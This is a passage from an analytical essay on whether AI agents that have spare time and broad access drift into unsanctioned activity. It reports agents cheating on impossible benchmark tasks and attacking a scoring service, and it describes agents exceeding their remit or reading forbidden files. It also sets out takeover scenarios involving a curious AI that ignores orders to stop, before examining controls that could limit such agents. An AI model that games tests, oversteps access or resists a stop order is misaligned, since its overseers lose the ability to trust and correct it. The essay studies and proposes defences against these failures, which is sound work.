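Comparing the rows can mislead. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together incidents caused by different failures. Evaluators also choose hard tasks to find a model's limits and examine the results closely, so most documented cases would involve hard tasks even if agents misbehaved equally often on easy ones. OpenAI's comparison avoids much of this problem because the solved and unsolved exercises came from the same benchmark.

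### What incident reports leave out

Someone who believes agents are curious could reply that these are the wrong records to search. Firewall alerts exposed ROME, unusual data transfers led AISI to its incident, and METR found cheating while looking for it. A database agent that spent three hours reading old manuals would trigger none of these checks, and its owner would probably never open the log.

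The way organisations select incidents could also keep ordinary exploration out of every incident list, even if it is very common. METR lists 44 incidents, and each had to be clearly against the user's intention. It chose the 18 from its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting. AISI mentions in passing that agents often explore a test environment to see what they can access, but it doesn't count this among its 19 unsanctioned actions.

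The effect could be large. Suppose harmless wandering is ten times as common as cheating, but one in ten cheating runs is reported and only one in a thousand wandering runs is. Reports of cheating would still outnumber reports of wandering by ten to one.

This reply is more convincing for harmless wandering than for serious breaches. The same alarms should detect an agent breaking into another company whatever its motive, so the shortage of known break-ins driven by curiosity is some evidence that curiosity rarely causes serious harm at present, provided investigators can recognise it as the motive.

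Investigators may not be able to tell why an agent went beyond its instructions, because tool logs show only what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft European code of practice required companies to analyse the root causes of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet explained how. Written reasoning helps, but it may omit things that influenced the agent's choice. An agent trained to earn scores might describe any interesting detour as a way to improve its score. Investigators could also see curiosity where there is none, because an agent's exclamations may be a habit of style and reveal little about what drives it.

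To find out how common harmless off-task exploration is, investigators would need to read a random sample of runs in which the agent finished early, the harness let it continue, and nothing went wrong. If they read 300 such runs and found no off-task exploration, they could be about 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 1% of them.

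## The argument that spare capacity leads to unsanctioned activity, premise by premise

Until someone reads such a sample, the case for expecting trouble from an idle agent rests mostly on an argument. It has five premises:

1. The agent has a motive that its task doesn't exhaust.
2. Its deployment leaves it time, budget and tools.
3. When the task no longer gives it direction, the motive does.
4. Some of the options that satisfy the motive best lie outside the remit.
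5. The agent's regard for the remit doesn't outweigh the motive.

If all five premises hold for long enough, the agent will eventually do something nobody authorised. But someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together only about a 33% chance.

### A motive that outlasts the task

Elon Musk gave a popular version of the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that carmakers probably shouldn't put too much intelligence into a car because it might get bored. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the car will not get bored.

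Musk assumes in his remark that boredom comes with intelligence, and a respectable argument supports this. An agent that doesn't fully know its world has to choose between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. If it never looked, it could be stuck with a poor method forever, so perhaps every capable agent has to tire of what it is doing sometimes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this argument in his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. According to MinibearRex's 2013 summary, the essay starts from the idea that human boredom is oddly specific. People want to get bored with playing one level of a video game over and over, even if the pixels change shade, but they don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking.

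Yudkowsky then considers an AI that wants only paperclips. It would put resources into finding better ways to make them as long as the search was worthwhile, then repeat the best method it had found. People evolved a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and they now want novelty for its own sake, but the AI never needs to develop that desire.

A made-up example shows when such a maximiser would stop exploring. Suppose its best method makes 100 paperclips an hour, and an hour-long experiment has a 10% chance of finding one that makes 105. The maximiser gives up 100 paperclips to run the experiment and gains an average of 0.5 an hour afterwards, so the experiment is worthwhile only if more than 200 hours of production remain. If the better method would add only half a paperclip an hour, more than 2,000 hours must remain. A database agent that has delivered its work and expects no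 more has no future production for an experiment to improve.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that intelligence doesn't require a love of novelty, but a trained model could still have one. If exploration helps a model on hard tasks during training, it could become a lasting habit, as it did in people through evolution. Several recent Claude models favour inventive work when Anthropic lets them choose. The premise is therefore plausible for some models, and developers have to check each one.

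An agent without a novelty drive can also have a motive that outlasts its task. Bostrom's paperclip maker can never be certain that it has made enough paperclips, so it always has a reason to keep acting.

### Time, budget and tools

People tend to set budgets to fit slow jobs. If a company allows eight hours per run because one job in a hundred needs that long, and the median job takes twenty minutes, half of its runs leave more than 95% of the time unused. Permissions are similar, since a role broad enough for the most demanding job is broader than the rest need.

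Many harnesses end the run when the model reports that it is done, so the agent never gets much of this spare time. Computing also costs money, so a company has a reason to shut down idle agents even if it never thinks about safety. The premise about spare capacity is therefore the easiest of the five to make false.

The premise is true of some systems, though. OpenClaw wakes its agents every 30 minutes, and GenericAgent starts choosing its own work once the user has been away for 30 minutes. Ending the run on completion also doesn't stop an agent that is waiting for approval, or one that never finishes because its job is impossible.

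### What takes over when the task gives no direction

This premise is close to a theorem for an agent that maximises a sum of rewards. When every option earns the same task reward, the agent chooses between them based on the curiosity reward, even if that reward is tiny.

Language models don't explicitly add up rewards as they work, and they may be strongly inclined to stop, since they have presumably had a lot of practice at giving an answer and ending their turn. Kozachek and Srivastava left agents with a folder and no task. Most of them wrote nothing and often reread the same files, so they probably weren't directed by a drive for novelty.

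But a harness that keeps waking an agent gives it many chances to do something other than stop. If an agent does nothing 99 out of every 100 times it is woken, the harness wakes it 48 times a day, and each occasion is independent, the chance that it starts something at least once on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 38%. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were on roughly this schedule, and the researchers saw them start projects only when someone asked, so their rate was probably much lower than 1%.

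The evidence so far suggests that agents with spare capacity usually stop or repeat themselves, but that a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.7 on its island, can find plenty to do when its harness prevents it from stopping.

### Whether the best options are off limits

Simple counting gives this premise some support. Suppose an agent can reach 2,000 folders and has permission to read 1,900 of them, and that permission is unrelated to how interesting a folder is. The most interesting folder then has a 5% chance of being forbidden, but the chance that at least one of the twenty most interesting folders is forbidden is about 64%.

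*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a deeper conflict between creativity and control in open-ended search, which uses algorithms that keep producing new things, as evolution does. Such algorithms can be used to design neural networks, for example. Some of the same difficulties apply to deployed agents with spare capacity, though the paper doesn't discuss such agents.

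In ordinary training, the reward usually measures what the designer wants directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about what will eventually produce the result the designer wants. A designer who hopes for intelligence might reward simulated creatures only for surviving and reproducing. The creatures may then develop desires that differ from both the reward and the designer's hopes, much as evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they desire sex and use birth control. The designer has so little direct influence over the result that it will be hard to predict, let alone keep within limits.

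To illustrate the conflict, Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, while in the other a central agency decides what they work on and whom they tell. The free society will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include new weapons.

They also pose a problem they call selective discovery, which is to find good options without ever trying a disastrous one. A simple benchmark would be to discover as many new ways for a robot to move as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. This is hard if the robot can only find a wall by hitting it. An agent in an office often has an advantage, because an instruction or a refused login marks a folder as forbidden before the agent opens it. But if its role gives it access that its task doesn't need, it may get no warning.

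Written limits can also go out of date. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance for an open-ended system may become ineffective as the system changes. For instance, instructions for tidying a database probably don't cover a program the agent decides to write five hours later.

Agents can easily find novelty in permitted activities, which is a problem for this premise. A model that enjoys inventing systems of music can do so for hours without opening a folder. One source of novelty can also replace another. If a locked folder is only slightly more interesting than an open one, a slight regard for the rules is enough to make the agent choose the open one.

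Control is harder to replace, because an administrator role lets an agent do things that no amount of permitted reading would. The premise is therefore strongest for an agent that seeks empowerment. But there is little evidence that current models seek it, and none of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities.

### Regard for the remit

Agents sometimes knowingly cross a limit, as many did in the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents had a test to pass, which may have given them a much stronger reason to break a rule than curiosity would.

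Suppose an agent assigns a penalty of 1 to breaking a rule and a value of 10 to passing a test. It will break the rule if doing so raises its chance of passing by more than ten percentage points. If reading an unfamiliar folder is worth only 0.05 to the same agent, it will never break the rule to read the folder. An agent could therefore cheat often under pressure and still follow the rules in its spare time.

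This defence relies on a fixed weight for the agent's regard for its remit, but that weight probably varies. An agent told to "merge the duplicates and touch nothing else" might think the rule applies only until the merging is done. After that, the rule would no longer restrain it, and 0.05 would be enough to make it overstep. Qu and colleagues saw agents overstep more often without an explicit statement of scope, which suggests that agents' restraint depends heavily on what they think the rules are.

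Ecoffet and colleagues raise the further problem that designers of open-ended systems may want agents to go beyond what the search rewarded. Evolution rewarded people only for surviving and reproducing, yet people came to pursue justice, love and creativity. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from going beyond evolution's incentives. A developer who hopes for something similar from an AI can't also expect it to stick closely to its original incentives.

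The paper gives examples on both sides of whether people can shape such a system afterwards. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the people who released cane toads in Australia caused great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem the toads were meant to fix.

### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent doesn't make every premise more likely.

| Premise | How capability could strengthen it | How capability could weaken it |
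|---|---|---|
| A motive that outlasts the task | More things become learnable, so a drive to learn has more to pursue | Planning replaces trial and error, so exploring is less useful |
| Spare capacity | The same job uses less of the budget | People assign longer and harder jobs |
| The motive takes over | The agent can carry out projects of its own | The agent is better at recognising when the user wants it to stop |
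| The best options are off limits | The agent exhausts permitted material sooner and can get past more barriers | The agent can invent interesting material for itself |
| Regard for the remit is too weak | The agent finds more loopholes and ways to hide a breach | The agent understands unstated limits better |

An agent that can't get past a password may never show that it is willing to break the rule the password enforces. If its successor is equally willing but can get past the password, its behaviour will seem to have become worse although only its ability has changed, which could surprise developers.

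Copies of a model also tend to share its motives, so incidents could come in clusters. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a troublesome motive that would cause an incident in one run out of 10,000. Over a million runs, the company using it should expect ten incidents on average, but it will probably see none, or about a hundred if the model has the motive.

### A cataloguing agent with a free afternoon

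Suppose a library asks an agent to catalogue 3,000 scanned letters. The agent finishes at noon, but its run continues until five. It can use its login to reach the rest of the library's network, including 20,000 digitised books, staff email, borrowing records and a donor's file that the library has promised to keep closed until 2040. Its instructions allow it to read the books in its spare time but forbid it to access the rest of the network.

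An agent that only wants new material doesn't need to break a rule. At one minute per book, the permitted collection would last 333 hours, and the agent has five. It would have to read nonstop for about two weeks before a shortage of permitted books gave it a reason to open locked files.

Suppose one of the letters mentions a quarrel with the donor, and only the closed file explains it. If the agent wants to know what the quarrel was about, reading the 20,000 books won't satisfy it. A general taste for novelty kept the agent reading until it found the question, but specific curiosity, the desire for one particular answer, draws it towards the closed file. The agent might read the file, find the explanation and go back to the books.

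An agent that wanted control might instead ignore both the letters and the books and try to get a librarian's administrator role at one minute past noon.

Whether the curious agent opens the file depends on how it understands the rule. If it sees the lock as a technical obstacle, a good question may be enough to make it try. It has a stronger reason not to try if it understands that the library made a promise to a person. An experimenter could test this by giving every agent the rule but telling only some of them the reason for it.

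### Two agents with the same log

Now suppose the library runs two cataloguing agents. Both finish at noon and spend an hour on the server that holds the library's quality-checking software, which is outside their remit. They open the same files in the same order. One is curious about how the software works, while the other wants to make sure its catalogue will pass.

The library then offers both agents harder work that they are allowed to do, such as deciphering letters in a code nobody has broken. The curious agent now has something better to learn and should lose interest in the server. The other agent still has a catalogue that could fail, and now has a second task to protect, so it should go back to the server when it can.

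However, any new job could keep an agent away from the server just by filling its time. A fair test would therefore compare the coded letters with routine letters that take just as long, and leave the agents some free time in both cases. The library could also tell the agents that it has accepted their catalogues and won't reconsider.

| What the library does | Curious agent | Agent securing its score |
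|---|---|---|
| Assigns hard but learnable work | Loses interest in the server | Returns when it has time |
| Assigns routine work of the same length | Returns when it has time | Returns when it has time |
| Accepts the catalogue irrevocably | Keeps exploring the server | Loses interest in the server |

An agent that returned to the server in all three cases would fit neither description. It might be seeking control of the server or repeating a habit from training.

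The harder work has to be learnable. If the coded letters were random marks, an agent driven by learning progress would soon stop earning reward from them and go back to the server, and so look like the other agent. That is one reason the Hugging Face incident, with its many impossible exercises, isn't a good test of this kind.

Even learnable work would keep the curious agent occupied only for a while. Once it had broken the code and the remaining letters had become routine, it might become interested in the server again.

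### Would a curious machine protect people?

Some people see curiosity as a protection against dangerous AI rather than a source of risk. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber predicted that machines smarter than people would be "super interested in us" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation. Later they would be more interested in one another and would move into space, where there is far more sunlight. He didn't expect them to exterminate people, pointing out that people are much smarter than frogs and there are still lots of frogs.

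This prediction fits Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity as a reward for learning progress. But under that theory, people are interesting only until the machine understands them. After that, their safety depends on the machine leaving them alone. Schmidhuber acknowledged in the same interview that people have accidentally wiped out many species.

Yudkowsky put another objection to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009, which *Taking the AI’s Perspective*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes. Schmidhuber had argued that a machine seeking simple explanations for what it observes would value people, because people produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could get simple explanations much more cheaply:

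1. It builds a device that turns a short secret number into a long string of digits that look random.
2. It observes the string, which it can't yet explain.
3. It reveals the secret number, which explains the whole string at once.
4. It builds more of these devices and does the same again.

If a 100-digit number generates a million digits, then each time that number is revealed, about 100 digits and a short program replace a million unexplained digits, which is a greater reduction than any conversation with a person could provide.

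A defender of curiosity could answer that a sensible machine would soon tire of the trick, since every string is essentially the same. A person would tire of it, just as they wouldn't be fooled by new pixel colours in an old game. But designers would then have to build in something like human boredom, which Yudkowsky argued in 2009 doesn't come automatically with intelligence.

(The trick also complicates the premise about off-limits options. An agent that could entertain itself this way would have no need to read anyone's files, but it might want more processors to run the devices on.)

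When Musk was starting the AI company xAI, he wanted its models to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, as part of a plan to make AI safe. Fortune (2023) quotes his argument that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together are probably less interesting than people. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

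Musk has kept to this view. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), reports an interview broadcast in October 2026 in which Musk said that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity develop and spread to other planets. He also suggested that AI might have little interest in controlling people, much as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. These ideas are hard to combine, because the AI has to find people interesting enough to want them to continue but not so interesting that it interferes with them.

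Musk made a better case in the interview with Patel. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and that the AI would lose its chance to see how humanity develops. This is a reasonable argument for caution, because a powerful AI could keep people alive with few of its resources and might never recover what it would have learned from them if it eliminated them.

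It doesn't follow that people would live well. When Patel pointed out that humans haven't tried to expand chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that humans have set up protected zones for them. Patel also suggested that an AI might turn people into something it found more interesting. Mowshowitz adds that an AI that disliked identical robots could make them different. Mowshowitz thinks Musk mostly compares humanity with rocks, but the AI would compare humanity with everything else it could create.

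The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), objects that being interested in something is different from caring about it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies they study usually come to harm. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. It might decide that simulated people take fewer resources to study than real ones. Even if it began by studying human happiness, it would eventually learn enough and move on, as scientists did after raising colonies of contented rats.

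*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that an AI that cared only about truth would have better uses for the resources that keep people alive, because happy, healthy and free people aren't an especially efficient way to produce truths.

Alexander also doubts that developers could create the right kind of curiosity. They would reward an AI for curious behaviour, but many different goals could produce that behaviour in training. An AI that explored lost cities and distant moons might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. If it became powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, which would leave no atoms to be uncertain about.

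Some of Alexander's scenarios are deliberately extravagant, and they concern an AI with far more power than the library's agent. The more practical objection is that an AI whose overriding goal is curiosity may have no reason to obey when its developer tells it to stop. A developer could instead order an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop. A very curious agent could still be safe if it also cared strongly about staying within its remit, but its safety would then come from that concern, not from its curiosity.

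In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber said that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because many users will give their systems different goals, some of which conflict with human ones. Even if curious machines did protect people, other machines might not.

In the library, an agent that found people especially interesting would be drawn to the staff email, the borrowing records and the donor's file, which are all off limits. Its interest might be a reason to want the donor's family to flourish, but it would also be a reason to read about their quarrel.

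## Design choices that limit what a spare agent does

The library could protect the donor's file without finding out why an agent wants to read it, by ending each run and cancelling the agent's login as soon as the library accepts the catalogue. This removes the spare capacity, so it works whether the cause is curiosity, a wish to secure the score or a leftover habit. The library loses any useful work the agent would have done in the afternoon. Agents that are stuck, waiting for a reply or kept running because a company wants them to be need other measures, most of which address only one or two causes.

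### Removing the curiosity reward after training

A developer who used a novelty bonus to help an agent learn could later drop the bonus, but this can change the agent's behavior only if training continues without it. If training stops when the bonus is dropped, the agent's policy is fixed, and an agent that has learned to open unread folders will go on opening them.

Further training on task reward alone will discourage the agent from delaying a delivery but not from wandering afterwards, when every action earns the same task reward. To discourage wandering too, the developer would have to include idle time in the training runs and deduct a little reward for every command the agent issues during that time.

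Fading out a bonus can also hurt an agent's performance. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a random-network bonus that shrank steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The researchers tried only one schedule, so a slower one might have worked better.

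Removing a novelty bonus only addresses a drive that came from that bonus. If a language model keeps trying because persistence earned it task reward, or acts curious because it learned a curious character from text, its developer has no separate bonus to remove.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping keeps the bonus but makes it cancel out over time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add a reward of the following form without changing which policy is best:

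F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and γ is the discount factor. Φ, the potential, is any score the designer gives to states. Suppose Φ is 3 in an unfamiliar folder and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.99. The agent earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 for entering the folder, loses 0.03 for each step it stays, and loses 3 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, discounting reduces that loss to 2.97, so the visit's total reward is zero. Longer visits also total exactly zero.

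The general proof works the same way. Over a run of N steps, the added rewards have a discounted total of

γᴺ·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

because everything in between cancels. The agent can't change its first state, so the second term doesn't affect its choices. In an endless run, the first term shrinks to nothing. In a run that ends, though, an agent could profit by finishing in a high-scoring state such as the unfamiliar folder. Grzes fixed this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of the run.

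*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen without such a rule. A simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles and never arrived. With a potential based on distance, the reward it gained while approaching the goal would have been cancelled by the reward it lost while moving away. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any change to the reward that isn't based on a potential may make a worse policy score best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

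Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different starting estimates of what its options are worth. The potential is therefore like a first guess, which the agent can correct through experience.

An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't have this form. It depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, since a folder that gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit gives less on the second. The agent also loses none of the bonus when it leaves the folder.

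Forbes and colleagues (2024) convert such a bonus by adding it to the reward as usual and subtracting it later, either at the end of the run or after a fixed number of steps. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps for a reward of 1. An ordinary bonus could lead the agent to delay reaching the goal. In one set-up, waiting one step next to the goal reduced its reward by 0.005, but visiting the same square a second time added 0.01.

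| Reward in that set-up | Average steps per run after training |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 (it almost never reached the goal) |
| Ordinary bonus | 60.5 |
| Bonus repaid at the end of the run | 51.8 |
| Bonus repaid after ten steps | 37.1 |
| Bonus repaid after one step | 36.3 |

The three repayment methods in the table also subtract the average bonus from each bonus. Without that adjustment, two of them never learned to reach the goal reliably.

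Repayment worked much worse in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. When Forbes and colleagues tried it there in 2025, agents that repaid the bonus at the end never scored, and agents that repaid it after one step scored less than those with an ordinary bonus. Each repayment has to make up for discounting, so it grows with the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step run requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last.

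The 2025 paper proposes a method that changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is preferable. If an action is worse for the task, for example, the method cuts its bonus until the action is also worse overall. The most successful version, which phased in these corrections during training, outscored the ordinary bonus over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). This evidence is modest because the researchers tried several versions. The method also depends on good estimates of the task reward and bonus that each action will lead to.

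If shaping worked perfectly, the database agent would gain nothing from exploring after delivery, because the net reward for every folder visit would be zero. The constraint that Chen and colleagues placed on curiosity doesn't remove the incentive to explore once the task is done. Shaping alone still gives the agent no reason to stop, but a small penalty for each command would. With an ordinary bonus, the penalty has to be larger than the bonus, while with perfect shaping any penalty is enough.

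The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. Forbes and colleagues point out that offsetting the bonuses late makes it hard for an agent to learn that they are worthless in the long run. The delay helps during training by keeping the agent exploring, but if training stops too soon, the agent may never learn that the bonuses are worthless. Their 2024 method also excludes most empowerment rewards, which depend on what the agent does later, so it gives no guarantee against a drive for control. Their 2025 method removes that restriction, but they tested it only with a novelty bonus.

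### A definition of done

Shaping doesn't help with an agent that keeps working because it isn't sure it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide when to stop. Most rely on a signal from the model, such as an answer with no tool calls. Many also limit the number of turns or the budget, but the survey treats these limits as a backstop and doesn't count reaching one as evidence that the task is complete. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in endless loops, adds timeouts and retry limits to the common backstops.

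*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent submits a certificate with evidence that it has done what the task required. An ordinary program then checks the certificate against the written requirements and a record of the agent's actions that nobody can alter. For the database, the requirements might be that no two records share a customer number, every date is valid and the backup still exists. If the company ends the run when the check passes, the agent has no reason to keep inspecting its work.

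Those requirements are easy to get wrong. An agent could satisfy "Every date is valid" by deleting every record with a bad date from the database. An overly strict requirement could keep the agent working after the job is effectively done.

A simpler option is to tell the agent that it may answer if it hasn't found any evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested this on agents that tended to keep searching after they had judged the results useless. Permission made one small model, Qwen3-8B, stop sooner, but the model stopped regardless of the evidence. In a version of the test where the source of information recovered after three failures, it answered 55% of questions before receiving any real result.

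Telling agents they had a limited budget made them stop at the deadline, regardless of what they had found. Even a model with the stopping rule in its prompt only partly based its decisions about when to stop on the evidence. Stronger models may do better, but for models like these, the harness should enforce the rule.

### Credit for reporting that a task is impossible

When a task has no solution, an agent can use a perfect definition of done only to recognize that it has failed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests what models do in this situation by altering coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

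Training can encourage agents to cheat on impossible tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for a solution that passes the tests and nothing for anything else. If it knows that its task is impossible, an honest report gets it nothing, while cheating that escapes detection one time in ten gets it an average reward of 1. A reward of 4 for any report of impossibility would help, but the agent would then get more reward on average by reporting that a task was impossible whenever its chance of solving it was below 40%.

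A better rule gives a reward of 4 only if the task is impossible, so agents benefit from giving up mainly when that is the right choice. An agent that is 90% sure the task is impossible can expect 3.6 from reporting that, and at most 1 from an honest attempt. An agent that is only 20% sure, with a 30% chance of solving the task, can expect 0.8 from reporting and 3 from trying.

Even so, cheating on a task that the agent knows is impossible has a higher expected reward than a correct report, unless graders catch more than 60% of the cheating. Deducting 10 points when an agent gets caught lowers that threshold to 30%. Developers also need tasks they know are impossible, so they have to build some and check them carefully.

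This measure targets agents' pursuit of a task beyond its limits, which best explains most of the known incidents. It might well have reduced the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face, since most of the exercises they discussed had never been solved by any model. But those agents also distrusted the scorer, so they would have needed a reason to believe that an honest report would count. The main risk is that models learn to give up too easily, as some users inside Anthropic said Mythos Preview did.

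### Waiting, approval and smaller budgets

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) shows how badly an agent can handle waiting. The company has AI agents run vending machines in offices. In one case, customers were asking for refunds that only the company's staff could issue, but the staff weren't responding. After half an hour, the chief executive agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was describing the delay as a nuclear apocalypse. It also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style.

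A harness could prevent this by suspending the agent until a reply arrives or a set time has passed. Andon Labs found that this kind of language tends to escalate as models interact with themselves and one another, so giving the agent fewer turns while it waits should help. But a suspended agent can't respond to other changes, such as a customer withdrawing a request.

Andon Labs also requires human approval for consequential actions. After a customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend on algorithms, one of the vending agents wrote an email proposing to license some from MIT, and a reviewer stopped it. Approval can stop an unsanctioned action whatever its cause, if the reviewer recognises it. But it takes staff time, and each request leaves the agent waiting again.

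A smaller budget limits how much an agent can do, whatever its motive. Suppose a company gives each of 100 jobs eight hours, but 95 of them need less than one. If every agent starts with one hour and has to ask for the other seven, the company grants 100 + 5 × 7 = 135 hours instead of 800. It could grant access to tools in the same way, starting with only the tables the agent needs for the first hour.

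The time limit also means the company has to handle five requests for more time. Agents that know about the limit may rush, or stop at the deadline without enough evidence. If they don't know about it, the harness may cut one off halfway through merging two records, so the harness needs a way to undo unfinished work.

### A list of permitted idle activities

A company that wants to use an agent's spare time could give it a list of allowed, reversible activities and forbid everything else. The database agent might be allowed to read technical manuals, test its repairs on a copy of the data, write suggestions for the morning, or stop. Such a list helps most against misread instructions, because the agent no longer has to guess whether "touch nothing else" still applies after it finishes. It also helps against curiosity if the permitted activities are interesting enough.

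GenericAgent's overnight session in 2026 shows what an agent might do under such a policy. While its user was away, the agent worked for at least about 15 rounds without further instructions. It checked which programs were using the computer's network connections and found that a stock-trading application was occupying 939 ports at 3 a.m. It also listed the programs, services and scheduled tasks that started automatically, and wrote tools to monitor them.

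The agent also visited technology sites and summarised what was popular. It went through 294 installed Python packages, found two known security flaws in one of them, and wrote another tool to check for such flaws. It fixed inconsistent names among its own history files. Its developers report that it stayed within its policy.

GenericAgent also has a planner for choosing what to explore in idle time. The planner scores each possible activity for breadth, depth, usefulness and innovation, with starting weights of 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. Breadth favours areas where the agent has few skills:

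B = 10·max(0, 1 − k/(m + 1))

where k is the number of skills the agent has in an area and m is the average across areas. If the average is 4, an area with no skills scores 10 and one with two skills scores 6. Half of the total weight therefore goes to filling gaps and trying new things, which amounts to a built-in novelty drive.

The planner can partly correct its own scoring. If an activity scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in the next 30 days, the planner reduces the weight of whichever quality contributed most to the score. This could gradually shift the agent away from useless exploration, but the developers don't yet have enough long-term data to know whether it does.

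Reversible activities can still do harm. The agent learned that its user was running a stock-trading program overnight, and nobody can undo that discovery. If the database agent copied a payroll table and then deleted the copy, it would still have read the salaries. A list of permitted activities therefore has to limit what the agent may read as well as what it may change.

The evidence for this approach is thin. The developers chose the overnight session from more than 500 to show what their system could do, so we can't tell from it how often such sessions go wrong. The company also has to pay for the computing, and someone has to check the new tools in the morning. Inviting agents to explore may also create activity that wouldn't otherwise have happened, since most of the agents that Kozachek and Srivastava left without a task wrote nothing.

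### Outlets for curiosity

A company could also give a curious agent somewhere safe to explore, such as the simulated island where Cloos and colleagues left their agents. Enriched cages seem to have made mink less eager to investigate whatever they encountered, and a richer environment might do the same for an agent. In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiments, agents that had files to read probed boundaries less, although novelty probably wasn't the reason.

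An agent might not need a simulated world. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes a background process that repeatedly draws two items from a system's memory and asks a model to find a connection between them. The system uses a second prompt to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and adds the best ideas to its memory. Gwern meant this to help language models produce original insights, but it would also give a curious agent something to do without access to anyone's files.

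An agent that searches its notes in pairs wouldn't run out of material quickly. A memory of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs, and each new note adds at least 1,000 more. But most pairs yield nothing useful, and Gwern roughly estimates that the search could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. A company probably wouldn't pay that just to keep an agent occupied when it could shut the agent down.

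Outlets might also strengthen the habit they are meant to satisfy, probably depending on what the agent keeps between runs. If developers train a model on its best daydreams, they reward it for letting its attention wander. If the agent keeps only its notes, it may start the next run with a list of intriguing questions, some of which it can answer only by reading a locked file. If it keeps nothing, the outlet can't strengthen a habit from one run to the next, but Gwern's process loses the accumulation of ideas that made it attractive.

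An experiment could test this objection. For twenty sessions, one group of agents would have an outlet for its spare time, while another could only stop when its assigned work was done. Both groups would keep the same kinds of notes about that work, and the first would also keep notes from the outlet. The experimenter would then remove the outlet and put an interesting but forbidden folder within reach of both groups. If the first group opened it more often, the outlet would have made things worse.

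Even a good outlet would not satisfy some motives. The library's agent could explore an island for hours and still want to know about the donor's quarrel. An agent that wanted control would prefer the administrator role. The outlet also needs secure boundaries, which the island lacked in its early trials.

### Testing the same agent under five workloads

To find out which of these measures an agent needs, its developer could vary how much work it has and keep the model, harness, tools and permissions the same. Every run would also include the same two forbidden folders, one containing something useful for the task and the other merely unfamiliar.

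| Workload | Set-up | What frequent breaches would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No task | The agent may use the time as it likes within the rules, or stop | A novelty drive or a learned habit |
| Finished task | The harness accepts the work irrevocably and keeps the run going | The same, with doubt about the score largely ruled out |
| Impossible task | The agent has no permitted way to succeed, but can report this | Pursuit of the task beyond its limits |
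| Easy task | The work takes twenty minutes of an eight-hour budget, and delivery ends the run | Overdoing the job, or delaying delivery in order to explore |
| Full workload | The agent has enough permitted work to fill its time | A cause other than spare capacity, such as a misread rule |

The developer should keep the environment from changing on its own, as Kozachek and Srivastava did, so that any change must come from the agent. Counting breaches per spare hour as well as per run would help, because an agent with seven free hours has many more opportunities to break the rules than one with ten free minutes. If the agent broke the rules as often under a full workload as after finishing its tasks, shorter budgets alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

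The number of runs matters a great deal. If an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

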